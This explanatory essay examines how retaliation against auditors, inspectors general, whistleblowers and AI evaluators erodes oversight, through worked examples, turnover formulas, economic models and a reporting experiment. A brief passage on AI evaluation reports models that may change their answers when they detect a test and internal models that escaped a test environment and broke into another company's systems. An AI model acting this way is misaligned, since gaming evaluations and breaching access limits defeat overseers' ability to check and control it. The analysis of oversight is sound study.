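# Retaliation against overseers and its long-run effect on oversight

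## What retaliation does to an oversight body

Retaliation against overseers means punishing people or organisations for reports that displease someone with power over them. For example, a company might drop an auditor who questioned its accounts, or a ministry might transfer an inspector who closed a plant. Economists, lawyers, accountants and management researchers have studied such cases mostly separately and in different terms, so a few terms need defining first.

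An *overseer* is a person or body that checks another party and reports what it finds, either as a job (an auditor, an inspector) or by choice (a whistleblower). The *overseen party* is the party being checked. In the cases discussed here, it also has power over the overseer, such as the power to dismiss them. The *beneficiary* is whoever the overseer reports for, such as investors, a legislature or the public. An *adverse finding* is any report, opinion or verdict that the overseen party does not want, and *retaliation* is harm that someone does to an overseer because of one. Retaliation can include a failure to act. A European Union directive on protecting whistleblowers (2019) covers any work-related "act or omission" that a report prompts and that causes the reporter unjustified detriment, so it can apply to an employer who lets a contract lapse as well as to one who fires somebody.

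Many economics papers call the beneficiary the "principal". In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a model by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, a principal wants to rely on messages from a monitor (the overseer) to act against a misbehaving agent (the overseen party), and the agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor. The term can confuse readers because in ordinary speech a principal is the person in charge, which in a case of retaliation usually means the overseen party.

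### One office, two dismissals

A hypothetical office of ten inspectors checks the sites of a large government department. Each inspector visits ten sites a year that have a real problem, for a total of 100 problems. Five inspectors are strict and report eight problems in ten, while the other five are compliant and report two in ten. The office therefore produces 5 × 8 + 5 × 2 = 50 adverse findings a year.

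One strict inspector then files a damaging report, and the department, which controls the posts, dismisses her. Her successor happens to be just as strict, so the mix of people stays the same. Findings still fall because everyone in the office knows what happened. Suppose the five strict inspectors now stop reporting doubtful cases and report six problems in ten, while the compliant ones, who had little to fear, carry on as before. The total drops to 40. This effect is called *deterrence*, where the same overseers report less because they fear being punished for it.

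A year later the department dismisses a second strict inspector. No compliant inspector has lost a job in either year. This difference between the rates at which strict and compliant inspectors leave is *selective exit*, and strict inspectors who resign in frustration add to it too. While the post is empty, nobody visits ten of the problem sites, and findings fall to 34. The department then hires a compliant replacement, because strict candidates have heard about the office and apply elsewhere, and the department's official on the hiring panel wants someone easy to work with. This is *selective entry*, in which new overseers are less strict than those they replace because of who applies or who gets chosen.

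| Stage | Strict inspectors | Compliant inspectors | Adverse findings per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any dismissal | 5, reporting 8 in 10 | 5 | 50 |
| After the first, with an equally strict successor | 5, reporting 6 in 10 | 5 | 40 |
| After the second, post empty | 4, reporting 6 in 10 | 5 | 34 |
| Post filled by a compliant inspector | 4, reporting 6 in 10 | 6 | 36 |
| Threat lifted, same staff | 4, reporting 8 in 10 | 6 | 44 |

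The last row supposes that a new head of department promises to leave the inspectors alone and that they believe it. The strict inspectors go back to reporting eight in ten problems, but the total rises only to 44. The other six findings are still missing because different people now hold some of the posts, and they will stay missing until someone leaves and a stricter person takes over. The figures are invented, so they don't show which channel is larger in practice.

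Losing strict inspectors does lasting damage only if their replacements are less strict on average. The first dismissal did not change the mix of strict and lax inspectors, because the dismissed inspector's successor was also strict. But the mix can worsen even when hiring is unbiased. If half of all applicants are strict and the department picks among them without regard to strictness, an office that keeps losing strict inspectors will still become laxer, because only about half of their replacements will be strict.

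Anonymity, compensation and legal protection against reprisals reduce the harm inspectors risk by reporting. They help the strict inspectors who are still in post, but not the two who have gone. Limits on dismissal help keep inspectors in post, so their effect depends on when they are introduced. In the first year they would have saved both strict inspectors, but after the second replacement they would also protect six compliant ones from a reforming head of department. *Watchdogs at large* (Brookings, 2020), by Anne Joseph O'Connell, raises a real case of this problem. The US House of Representatives had passed a provision that would let presidents remove inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, only for listed causes, but it set no fixed terms. President Trump, whose dismissals had prompted the reform proposals, had by then submitted seven nominees that year for regular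 inspector general posts. Under the bill, they could have served for life once confirmed.

The remedy for selective entry is to change who chooses the overseers. For audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists proposals such as pooled funding and assigning auditors in rotation from a regulator's list. Both would give the developer less control over who audits it. A legal right to publish critical findings, which the paper also lists, mainly addresses deterrence.

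### What each overseer depends on

Whistleblowers earn their living from the party being overseen. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition from Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, which covers current or former members of an organisation who disclose wrongdoing under their employer's control to someone able to act on it. The employer controls their pay, duties and references, and colleagues can make their daily life miserable. The European directive justifies protection by this economic vulnerability. Under its preamble, ordinary complainants and bystanders don't need protection, because the accused party has no such power over them. The directive also protects contractors and suppliers, for whom retaliation means a cancelled contract, lost business or a place on a blacklist.

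An external auditor is in a similar position to the contractor. A listed company hires and pays the firm that checks its accounts, and two members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Lee and Crenshaw, called this conflict of interest obvious and inherent in *Who Watches the Watchers?* (2020). They quoted the law professor Lynn Stout, who said that people who get to pick their watchdog are "not going to choose the toughest animal around". Selective entry can therefore happen without any dismissal. A firm that loses a client may also lose more in other fees than in audit fees, since consulting, tax and other services brought the large accounting firms close to two-thirds of their revenue. In an article that Lee and Crenshaw cite, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore pointed out that a big firm can absorb the loss of a client, but an individual auditor's career may depend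 on that client.

US inspectors general are paid from public funds and have a legal right to examine their agency's records, but their tenure is insecure. Of the 70 inspectors general that federal statutes establish, the president nominates 35 and the Senate confirms them, while the heads of the bodies they examine appoint the other 35, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Whoever appoints an inspector general can generally also remove them, though some boards need a two-thirds majority. A president needs no particular cause but must notify Congress and give reasons. Early in 2025, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving that notice. Some observers cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that acting inspectors general, who fill vacancies temporarily, have a further reason for caution,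 because someone who hopes for the permanent job gains little by reporting problems or resisting the agency head. Others reply that acting inspectors general are typically career staff with the same legal powers and professional standards as permanent ones. The two views are compatible, since a career official can have full powers and still want the permanent job.

Evaluators of AI (people, organisations or AI models that score, test or audit an AI system) depend on the developer for access to the model they evaluate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes developers of the most capable systems as largely controlling what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read. A developer that dislikes a finding can retaliate without dismissing anyone, by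 not inviting the evaluator to test the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may therefore feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that put future access at risk. Independent researchers who probe models also risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to earlier work reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

Evaluators of AI may also be influenced by the models they judge. Unlike a set of accounts, a model produces the answers its evaluator relies on, and may change them if it detects a test. Evaluators increasingly need AI to do their work, too. In the summer of 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and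 colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because the incident was so large. This dependence involves no threat, so protecting evaluators from dismissal would not remove it.

### Why a fall in findings is hard to read

The number of adverse findings depends on both how much wrongdoing exists and how much of it overseers report. In the invented office, annual findings fell from 50 to 36. They would also have fallen to 36 if the department had fixed 28 of its 100 problems and its inspectors had remained as willing to report as before. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell which had happened. A rise is just as ambiguous. Findings went up by two when the empty post was filled, although the newcomer was laxer than the woman he replaced.

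Staff cuts are a third possible explanation. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis by Jaron León and Chris Piper of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government, which found that some inspectors general issued far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. By then, budget and staff cuts had reached at least some of their offices. Fear, changes in personnel and short staffing would each reduce the number of reports, so it is impossible to tell from that number alone how much each contributed to the drop.

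When inspectors report fewer faults, a *back-check*, an independent second measurement of the same thing, can show whether faults have actually declined. If a second team revisits a random sample of sites and finds as many faults as ever, the inspectors are reporting less. Without a back-check, one alternative is to judge the overseers' independence directly. A 1989 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, described independence as largely "a state of mind of the auditor" that a third party cannot easily assess.

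Research on whistleblowers can describe what happened to the person who spoke up, but it offers much less evidence on whether others in the workplace reported less afterwards, or on who took the vacant job. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 31 looked only at the whistleblower's side, and just one looked at other stakeholders, such as the colleagues whom retaliation might deter. Twenty-six of the studies included participants from the United States, and most collected data at only one point in time.

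### When removal is justified

Some overseers deserve to lose their posts because they are incompetent, biased or corrupt. An auditor who invents faults harms the beneficiary just as one who hides them does. The need to remove such people is the main argument against making overseers hard to dismiss, and opponents of such protection for inspectors general have said that it would keep agencies from removing poor performers. But a mistaken finding alone doesn't justify dismissal. The European Union directive protects people who report something false if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true, but not those who knowingly mislead.

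Most people first look at timing when they try to tell retaliation from justified removal. Under US law, a federal whistleblower must show that a disclosure contributed to the action against them. The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, explained that evidence that an official acted shortly after learning of the disclosure can be enough. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation when reporting is the overseer's job. An inspector general's office publishes throughout the year, so almost any removal date falls soon after an unwelcome report.

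The Federal Circuit's *Mouton-Miller v. DHS* (2025) shows how an agency can win a retaliation case even when it does not dispute that an employee's disclosures contributed to the action against her. Deborah Mouton-Miller was a supervisory auditor, still on probation, in the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security. She emailed managers that the office's audit templates left out steps that government standards require. In March 2018 the office found her performance unsatisfactory and moved her to a nonsupervisory job. In such cases, courts weigh the strength of the agency's evidence, any motive to retaliate, and the treatment of comparable employees who had reported nothing. Her supervisors testified that she micromanaged and was unwilling to take criticism, and the officials involved were not responsible for the templates. She pointed to a colleague who had kept her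 position after the office retracted one of her audits, but the court rejected the comparison because the colleague was past probation and not at fault. Since neither side had a valid comparison, the court treated that factor as neutral.

Overseers will often have no comparable cases, since most departments have a single inspector general. The stated reasons for a removal then matter more, if they are specific enough to check. In 2020 the White House told Congress only that the president no longer had "the fullest confidence" in two inspectors general, which no record could confirm or refute. The statute now requires a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days before the removal (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024).

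The choice of successor is a further clue, though not one of the three factors the court listed. In May 2020 President Trump replaced the Department of Transportation's acting inspector general, a career official, with Howard Elliott, a political appointee who was running the department's pipeline safety agency. This put Elliott in charge of examining a department he helped to lead. Such a choice is fair evidence of the kind of oversight the appointing party wants in future. It is weaker evidence of why the predecessor was removed, because a president can have good grounds for removing someone and still prefer a lenient replacement.

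When an overseer is dismissed, colleagues seldom get to read the case file. A justified dismissal a week after the overseer issues an adverse finding can therefore frighten them as much as retaliation would, unless the reasons are public and colleagues find them convincing.

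## Formal models of threats, turnover and silence

In the office of ten inspectors, the department dismissed two people and then stopped. If it kept dismissing inspectors every year, the office would still have some strict staff, because some of the new hires would be strict. The share of strict inspectors would settle at an intermediate level, which a short calculation can find. The calculation uses hypothetical figures, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of any real effect.

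### Where turnover leads

Suppose a strict overseer makes an adverse finding in a given year with probability *a*, and a compliant one does so with a smaller probability *b*. After such a finding, the overseen party removes the overseer with probability *r*. Overseers also leave for ordinary reasons, such as retirement, at a rate *e* that doesn't depend on what they report. A share *q* of replacements is strict.

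Strict overseers then leave at a yearly rate of *e* + *ar* and compliant ones at *e* + *br*. The mix changes only when a newcomer differs from the person she replaces. It settles when the number of strict overseers who give way to compliant ones equals the number of compliant overseers who give way to strict ones. With *s* as the strict share of the office, that means:

s × (e + ar) × (1 − q) = (1 − s) × (e + br) × q

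The long-run odds of strict to compliant overseers follow directly:

s / (1 − s) = [q / (1 − q)] × [(e + br) / (e + ar)]

The first bracket is the odds that a new recruit is strict. The second compares how long the two kinds of overseer last in the job.

If e = 0.10, a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and r = 0.5, 35% of strict overseers and 15% of compliant ones leave each year on average. If half of all recruits are strict, an office of 100 that starts with 50 strict overseers loses an average of 17.5 of them in the first year, along with 7.5 compliant ones. Half of the 25 newcomers are strict, which brings the number of strict overseers to 45. The strict share keeps falling toward 30%, more slowly each year. If the overseen party also influences hiring, so that only one recruit in five is strict, the share ends up at about 10%.

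| Long-run state of the office | Strict share | Findings per overseer per year |
|---|---|---|
| No removals, half of recruits strict | 50% | 0.30 |
| Removals, half of recruits strict | 30% | 0.22 |
| Removals, one recruit in five strict | 10% | 0.14 |
| Removals, half of recruits strict, fear cuts *a* to 0.3 | 37.5% | 0.175 |

In the last row, the dismissals also frighten the strict overseers, who report less and therefore keep their jobs longer. The office has more strict overseers than in the second row but produces fewer findings. It also has fewer dismissals, about nine per 100 overseers a year instead of eleven. Using dismissals to measure retaliation would therefore make the office with more frightened overseers look safer.

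If the threat ends and the frightened strict overseers believe it, they go back to 0.5 findings a year, and the office average jumps from 0.175 to 0.25. An office whose strict staff never held back has fewer of them left, so it starts its recovery at 0.22. From then on, both offices improve only through ordinary departures. With *r* at zero, a tenth of the staff leaves each year, so the gap between the strict share in the office and the strict share among recruits shrinks by 10% a year, and half of it remains after about 6.6 years. The decline covered half its distance in only about 2.4 years, because dismissals speed up turnover as well as skewing it. If only one recruit in five is strict, the strict share recovers to 20% rather than 50%.

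The calculation treats the risk of removal, the amount of fear and the quality of recruits as fixed. In practice they depend on people's choices, which economists have modeled.

### Why acting on every report makes silence cheap

In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), an early version of their model mentioned above, Chassang and Padró i Miquel work out when a threat will silence an overseer and how the beneficiary can respond. The beneficiary first announces how often it will intervene, for instance by sending investigators, after each of two possible messages from the overseer, "corrupt" or "not corrupt". Knowing these rates, the overseen party decides whether to be corrupt and tells the overseer how badly it will hurt her if investigators come. The overseer, who knows whether the party is corrupt, then sends the beneficiary one of the two messages, which nobody can verify.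 The overseen party never sees her message, only whether investigators come.

If overseers always told the truth, the best policy would be to intervene whenever an overseer reported corruption and never otherwise. Corruption would be unprofitable, and investigators would waste no time on honest parties. But under this policy, the arrival of investigators proves that the overseer talked. The overseen party threatens to ruin her if they arrive, so she keeps quiet and they stay away. The party never has to carry out its threat, so an outsider would see no retaliation, even though fear of it explains her silence.

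The remedy is for investigators to sometimes intervene even when the overseer reports "not corrupt". The overseen party has promised to punish the overseer whenever investigators come, so it will now sometimes have to punish an overseer who reported as it asked. Punishing people is a burden for the overseen party, and it can no longer keep overseers silent without sometimes bearing that burden.

The paper's worked example shows how much noise is needed to make silencing the overseer unprofitable. The overseen party gains 5 from corruption, loses 10 if it is corrupt and the beneficiary intervenes, and loses 20 for each unit of harm it does to the overseer. The overseer values an intervention against a corrupt party at 4 if she asked for it and at 1 if she had covered for the party. If the beneficiary acts on half of all "corrupt" messages and 4% of "not corrupt" ones, a threat of about 4.3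 units of harm is enough to silence her. The overseen party then has a 4% chance of bearing the losses from both the intervention and the reprisal, an expected loss of about 3.8. This is less than the 5 it gains, so it is corrupt and nobody reports it. If the beneficiary instead acts on 6% of "not corrupt" messages, the expected loss from silencing her rises to 5.9, which exceeds the gain. If the overseen party lets her speak, it has an even chance of losing 10, which cancels the gain from corruption. The break-even rate is a little over 5%.

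Under the best policy in this example, the beneficiary ignores half of the accusations. If it acted on all of them, it would have to intervene after about 10% of the "not corrupt" messages to give the overseer the same cover. Because the policy deters all corruption, every one of those interventions would fall on an honest party. Ignoring half of the accusations halves the number of these needless interventions.

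The result depends on retaliation also hurting the overseen party. If that party could hurt the overseer without any harm to itself, it could silence her under any policy that responded to her message. Laws that penalize reprisals more heavily therefore make noise more effective, even if they stop few reprisals directly. The beneficiary also has to stick to its announced rates of intervention, because if it quietly drops the interventions that look pointless, the remaining ones reveal that the overseer complained. Adding more overseers doesn't remove the need for noise. When the beneficiary never intervenes without a complaint, the overseen party can threaten all the overseers at once, just as officials may cut off a whole village after someone complains.

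Noise also works only if it is at least partly secret who reported what. It can protect an employee who calls a regulator, but it would do little to protect an auditor who signs a critical opinion or an inspector general who publishes a report.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer one real case, which they call merely suggestive. Until 2004, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which investigates company accounts, opened a case only after a credible complaint. It then began to examine a significant number of companies every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints averaged 4 a year from 1999 to 2004 and 50 a year from 2005 to 2011. A company's own auditor is well placed to complain, and under the old system a company under investigation could easily guess who had done so. But the panel may also have become better known once it was more active, which alone could have increased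 complaints.

Officials may find it awkward to investigate people nobody has accused while ignoring some accusations. The paper therefore adds the noise to the record itself. The overseer privately picks one of two lotteries, and the record shows only whether the lottery produced a flag. The beneficiary investigates every flag, but no flag proves that the overseer made an accusation. The beneficiary can still estimate what share of overseers did. If the "corrupt" lottery produces a flag half the time, the "not corrupt" lottery produces one 5% of the time, and 14% of the records carry a flag, then (14 − 5) / (50 − 5), or 20%, of the overseers picked the "corrupt" lottery. Survey researchers have long used a similar method for embarrassing questions, but they usually rely on respondents to scramble their own answers, and an overseer under threat could give the safe answer instead.

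### What a count of reports can reveal

A fall in findings may mean less wrongdoing or less reporting, as in the ten-inspector office. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove the stronger result that, under any single policy that intervenes some of the time after each message, a given rate of complaints is compatible with any level of corruption, from none to universal.

Comparing two policies can reveal more if the ratio between the two intervention rates stays the same. A beneficiary might intervene after 20% of "corrupt" messages and 2% of the others, then double both rates. An overseer's cover depends only on the ratio, which is still ten to one, so her reports will change only if the overseen party's conduct has changed. If complaints fall from 30% of cases to 18%, at least 12% of the overseen parties must have stopped being corrupt. The true figure could be much higher, since the calculation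 misses corruption that nobody reported under either policy. This lower bound holds even if some overseers enjoy making false accusations.

It fails if the ratio changes too. In one of the paper's examples, a new policy intervenes more often and gives overseers more cover. Complaints drop from 70% to 30%, which would look like success to a reformer who tracked only complaints, but corruption rises from zero to 30%. The original complaints all came from malicious overseers accusing honest parties, and those complaints stop. Elsewhere, the extra interventions make honesty less rewarding, and some parties turn corrupt.

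This method suits a government that has hundreds of clinics or road projects and can try different policies on different groups of them. It is of little use to a department with one inspector general. The paper also recommends checking the method against a small number of direct measurements of corruption, which a back-check provides.

Findings can also be missing because the beneficiary of the oversight decided they weren't worth the trouble. *Monitoring, Performance Reviews, and Retaliation*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a firm, a supervisor and a worker who retaliates against both when a bad review takes his pay below a default level. The firm chooses how much retaliation to tolerate, and tolerating more makes the reviews more informative. Under the best contract, the firm pays the worker the same for moderately bad work as when the supervisor saw nothing useful, which avoids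 retaliation over small failings. This would produce the inflated, bunched ratings that researchers often observe in firms. Supervisors who give such ratings may be serving the firm's interests as well as protecting themselves.

### Who wants the job

Threats can also change the share of strict recruits by changing who applies. The closest formal treatment, *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), concerns applicants' ability rather than their strictness. Its title, "silver or lead", refers to the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. The threats in the model include lawsuits and smear campaigns as well as violence.

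Suppose that an official earns 100 and a pressure group wants a favour from him. Granting it would bring guilt or a risk of discovery, which is as bad for him as losing 30. If the group can only bribe him, it offers exactly 30, because it holds all the bargaining power, and he ends up with 100 whether he accepts or refuses. If the group can also threaten him with harm worth 20, refusing leaves him with 80. A bribe of 10 is then enough, since 100 + 10 − 30 is also 80. The group pays 20 less, and the official ends up with 80 instead of 100 whether he accepts or refuses.

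People who consider applying foresee the threats and compare the job with what they could earn in private business. The recruiter sees everyone's ability and picks the best applicant. If threats reduce the job's worth from 100 to 80, it attracts somebody who could earn 80 elsewhere instead of somebody who could earn 100. A group that makes threats only to win a favour therefore lowers the quality of the whole service. Raising the wage would help, but the public would have to pay more for officials of the same ability, and much more if the threats were violent.

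Without threats, the decline in the model disappears, however common bribery is. If officials could bargain, bribes would make the job more attractive. The result also depends on the assumption that private-sector employees face less of this pressure. If threats were as common in business as in government, able people would have no reason to prefer business.

In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, honest and corruptible officials both end up with 80, so honest people have no more reason to stay away than corruptible ones. The payoffs are equal because of the group's bargaining power. If corruptible officials could hold out for a larger bribe, they would end up with more than 80 while honest ones would not, and the pool of applicants would presumably tilt towards the corruptible. Threats clearly lower *q* only in that modified version.

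In one extension of the model, a decline in the quality of officials leads to further decline. Less able officials enforce the law badly, which makes threats easier to use, which drives away more able candidates. A country can then get stuck with weak officials even though it would have kept good ones had it started from a better position. A temporary crackdown on threats might permanently shift it to good officials. The turnover model has no such trap, because the mix of officials always drifts back towards the mix among recruits.

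During Argentina's 2002 crisis, banks found it easy to take legal action against the central bank officials who regulated them. The central bank's new president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because he had trouble attracting distinguished professionals to its board. Congress refused, and he resigned. In the model, immunity protects honest officials from false accusations but also protects corrupt officials from true accusations. It reduces corruption where courts are so weak that they mostly punish the wrong people, but increases it where courts work well, although it can still attract abler officials there.

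### Why both extremes apply

Applicants weigh more than pay and danger. Canice Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) starts from the observation that many officials work hard because they care about what happens to the people they deal with. Whether that is useful depends on the job. A patient who may need heart surgery wants an accurate diagnosis, so a doctor who cares about patients will diagnose carefully. A tax cheat wants the inspector to make a mistake, so an inspector who sympathises with the people she checks has little reason to be thorough, while one who dislikes them has a good reason. Prendergast concludes that the tax authority does best with inspectors who are biased against those they inspect.

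The authority may not get the inspectors it wants, because it can't see how applicants feel about taxpayers. The people most hostile to taxpayers apply because thorough work satisfies them. The most sympathetic also apply, because they expect that someone stricter would otherwise take the post, and they can spare taxpayers some pain by doing the job badly. They care enough to risk losing their pay if a superior catches their errors. People with moderate views don't care enough either way and look for other work. The authority ends up with both the inspectors it most wants and the ones it least wants, much like the split between strict and compliant overseers in the turnover model.

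This split occurs only if possible applicants have strong and varied feelings and wages are low enough that some people don't apply. If pay is so high that everyone applies, the authority gets a random sample of the population. Even below that level, raising pay can backfire, because it may attract more people who want the money than people who want to do the work. If the authority could see applicants' attitudes, it would hire the ones it wanted.

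The model also assumes, less obviously, that applicants care about the outcome and not about their own part in it. Prendergast points out that, if this were literally true, pacifists would join the army in wartime because they would kill fewer people than the soldiers who would otherwise serve. Most pacifists don't join, because they refuse to kill anyone themselves. Similarly, a sympathetic person who hated fining people might never become an inspector, which would leave the office with fewer lenient inspectors.

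This model does not include retaliation. If it did, a penalty for adverse findings would probably act like a pay cut for thorough inspectors only. The least committed of them would stop applying, while inspectors who join to go easy on taxpayers would lose nothing.

Scrutiny can deter people from doing their jobs even when nobody intends it as retaliation. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (Prendergast, 2001) presents evidence from the Los Angeles Police Department. When oversight increased, officers appear to have cut back on fighting crime to avoid investigation. The investigations were meant to control misconduct, but an officer who made fewer arrests had less to fear from them.

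### When the powerful choose a weak overseer

A party that picks its own overseer may choose a weak one even when it badly needs good information. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, study a ruler who doesn't know whether his rivals are strong enough to overthrow him. An adviser can find out. The ruler needs an expensive defence if the danger is real, but otherwise it would be a waste.

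An adviser who sees a threat to the ruler can profit from hiding it. He can assure the ruler that all is well, let him fall and collect a reward from the new regime. But if the adviser has misjudged the threat and the ruler survives, the ruler will punish him.

Suppose that the ruler is in danger one time in five, and that an adviser earns 1 if he stays loyal and loses 4 if he is punished for betrayal. A perfectly competent adviser who sees danger knows that it is real, so he will betray the ruler for any reward above 1. A less competent adviser also spots every real danger, but he sees danger half of the time when the ruler is safe. The danger he sees is therefore real only one time in three. This uncertainty keeps him loyal unless the reward for betrayal is above 11.

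The ruler thus has to weigh better advice against a higher chance of betrayal. The more he would lose by falling from power, the less competent the adviser he picks. Egorov and Sonin derive a cycle from this result. A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but he must expect the same treatment if he loses power. His stakes rise, so he appoints weaker advisers and makes worse decisions. Under some conditions, the model also has a stable outcome in which rulers spare their opponents, expect to be spared in turn, and can risk appointing competent advisers.

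All this depends on a rival who is willing to reward betrayal. Without one, a competent adviser poses no danger, and the ruler appoints the best he can find. The source of the threat also matters. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes a model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the agent himself may try to seize power.

The model fits oversight only loosely, because the adviser reports privately to the ruler who appointed him, while an auditor or inspector reports to someone else. In one respect the problem is worse for oversight. The ruler wants to hear about danger, which gives him a reason to value competence. An overseen party that wants to hide its faults lacks that reason, and would prefer a weak overseer even if it had no fear of betrayal. A company whose directors want to catch fraud by their own staff is closer to the ruler's position.

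These models are poorly suited to predicting how much worse an office will get. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author described the model in the first paper on rulers and their advisers as a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates.

### How long an overseer should stay

Selective exit is a reason for beneficiaries to keep strict overseers in post as long as possible, but *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2019) gives a reason to replace them.

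In their model, neither the overseer nor the overseen party knows whether she can detect manipulation, and each undetected manipulation makes both more doubtful. Suppose both start out 80% confident that she can, and that an able overseer has a 50% chance of catching a year's manipulation. Their confidence falls to 67% after one year without a detection, 50% after two and 33% after three. Her detection skills also go out of date unless she works to maintain them, and at some point she decides that the effort isn't worth it. The overseen party can then manipulate with almost no risk. This gives it a reason to manipulate early, beyond the immediate gain, because doing so tests her ability and, if she misses enough, leads her to stop trying.

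A strong reputation doesn't protect an overseer either. While the overseen party believes she would catch it misbehaving, it behaves well. She then has nothing to detect and earns no rewards for detecting, so she lets her skills slip until the overseen party begins testing her.

A term limit reduces the value of these tests. The overseen party gains little from discouraging an overseer who will soon leave, because it would have to start again with her successor. Marinovic and Szydlowski also find that overseers who have gone a long time without detecting anything start to accept bribes to hide what they do find, while newer ones refuse. The case for term limits depends on an overseen party that plans ahead, because one that thought only about today's gain would not test anybody, and limiting terms would not change its behaviour in this way.

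Nobody in this model threatens the overseer. A long-serving auditor who reports less each year may be discouraged or out of date rather than afraid, in which case stronger protection against dismissal would not help.

Where the overseen party does retaliate, a term limit also keeps the share of strict overseers higher and speeds its recovery, according to the turnover formula. Suppose shorter terms raise ordinary departures from 10% to 25% a year, and half of all recruits are strict. The long-run strict share under continuing removals then rises from 30% to 37.5%, because removals account for a smaller part of all exits. Once the removals stop, half of the remaining gap to 50% closes in about 2.4 years instead of 6.6.

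The benefit is much smaller if the overseen party influences hiring. If one recruit in five is strict, an office that starts half strict falls to 33% strict after one year with the shorter terms, compared with 37.5% without them. The shorter terms raise the long-run strict share slightly, from 10% to 13%, but the decline comes sooner because the overseen party has more posts to fill each year.

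## Laboratory and field experiments on people who report

An office's long-run strictness in the turnover formula depends heavily on *q*, the share of strict people among its recruits, but the formula takes *q* as given. An experimenter can decide who leaves, who may join and what everybody knows about the candidates. Reuben and Stephenson (2012) did this in *Nobody likes a rat*, using a game in which 192 students could lie for money.

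### Who gets back into the group

The students played in "societies" of twelve, each split into four groups of three. In each of nine rounds, the computer assigned every player random true earnings between 0 and 300 points. She then stated her earnings and received whatever she stated, so she could lie and collect up to 300. The others in her group saw both numbers. If anyone had overstated, each member could report the group to a central authority. Reporting was free and earned no reward. A single report triggered an inspection, and everyone in the group who had overstated lost three times the excess.

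A player who drew 100 and stated 200 therefore ended the round with 200 if nobody reported and −100 if somebody did. Compared with honesty, she stood to gain 100 or lose 200, so lying paid only if the chance of a report was below one in three. Her lie cost the other players nothing, so a selfish player had no reason to report it. A player who had also lied had a good reason not to report, since the inspection would catch both of them.

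After rounds three and six, the computer removed one randomly chosen member from every group of three. In half of the societies, it put these people back into groups at random. The paper's abstract calls these groups "fixed", although their membership changed. In the other societies, the remaining members voted on each candidate, and a single veto kept her out of their group. A candidate whom every group refused earned nothing for the next three rounds. Voters saw each candidate's average stated earnings over the last three rounds, whether she had reported anyone and whether she had paid a penalty for lying. Refusing people limited the voters' own earnings, because members of a group of two could earn at most 225 points a round.

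Where the computer assigned members at random, players who saw someone else lie reported it 32% of the time. Because one report was enough for a penalty, 56% of lies drew one, and the players who lied most earned less than the rest. Where groups voted, players reported 17% of the lies they saw, 24% of lies drew a penalty, and the players who lied most earned more than the rest. Assuming the authority caught large and small lies equally often, a player who overstated by 100 points lost an average of 68 points under random assignment and gained an average of 28 under voting. Players overstated 35% of the time under random assignment and 53% under voting.

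Seventy percent of voters vetoed candidates who had reported someone, while 48% vetoed candidates who had not. Candidates with suspiciously high stated earnings had the lowest veto rate, at 30%. Even among voters who had never lied, a candidate's record of reporting roughly doubled the odds of a veto. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that these voters expected to be tempted one day and didn't want a witness, or that they found reporters self-righteous, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

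Requiring a unanimous vote magnified this preference. If the two members of a group voted independently, a reporter would get in 9% of the time and a non-reporter 27%. If half of the applicants were strict (reporters), only a quarter of those admitted would be, so *q* would be 25%. These figures are rough because group members had shared experiences and probably often voted alike.

Everyone who lost a place in a group found it hard to join another. Of the 32 people who lost their places after round three in the voting societies, 17 found no group that would take them. In the later rounds, a fifth of the groups in the voting societies lied at every opportunity, while the randomly assigned societies had no such group. When Reuben and Stephenson simulated a random reshuffle of the players in the voting societies, only 4% of groups were wholly dishonest.

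The prospect of a vote also changed behaviour before anyone had voted. In the first three rounds, the two conditions differed only in whether players expected a vote. Players who expected one overstated 52% of the time, compared with 34% for the other players. Those expecting a vote also reported slightly less often, although there was more to report.

Reuben and Stephenson nevertheless attribute the lower reporting rate to sorting. They argue that honest players were as willing to report as ever but saw fewer lies, because they and the liars ended up in different groups. Their evidence is a regression that compares each player's choices across rounds, which leaves out anyone who never reported. These players were 53% of the total under voting and 28% under random assignment. The regression therefore cannot detect anyone who was deterred by the vote from the first round on. Deterrence and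 sorting probably both reduced reporting, in unknown proportions.

The design is still the most direct test of selective entry, because it removes the usual alternative explanations. The computer chose who left, so strict players could not leave at a higher rate than compliant ones. All candidates were equally productive, whereas a real whistleblower who can't find work may also have been a weak employee. Voters knew whether a candidate had reported anyone, which employers often have to guess.

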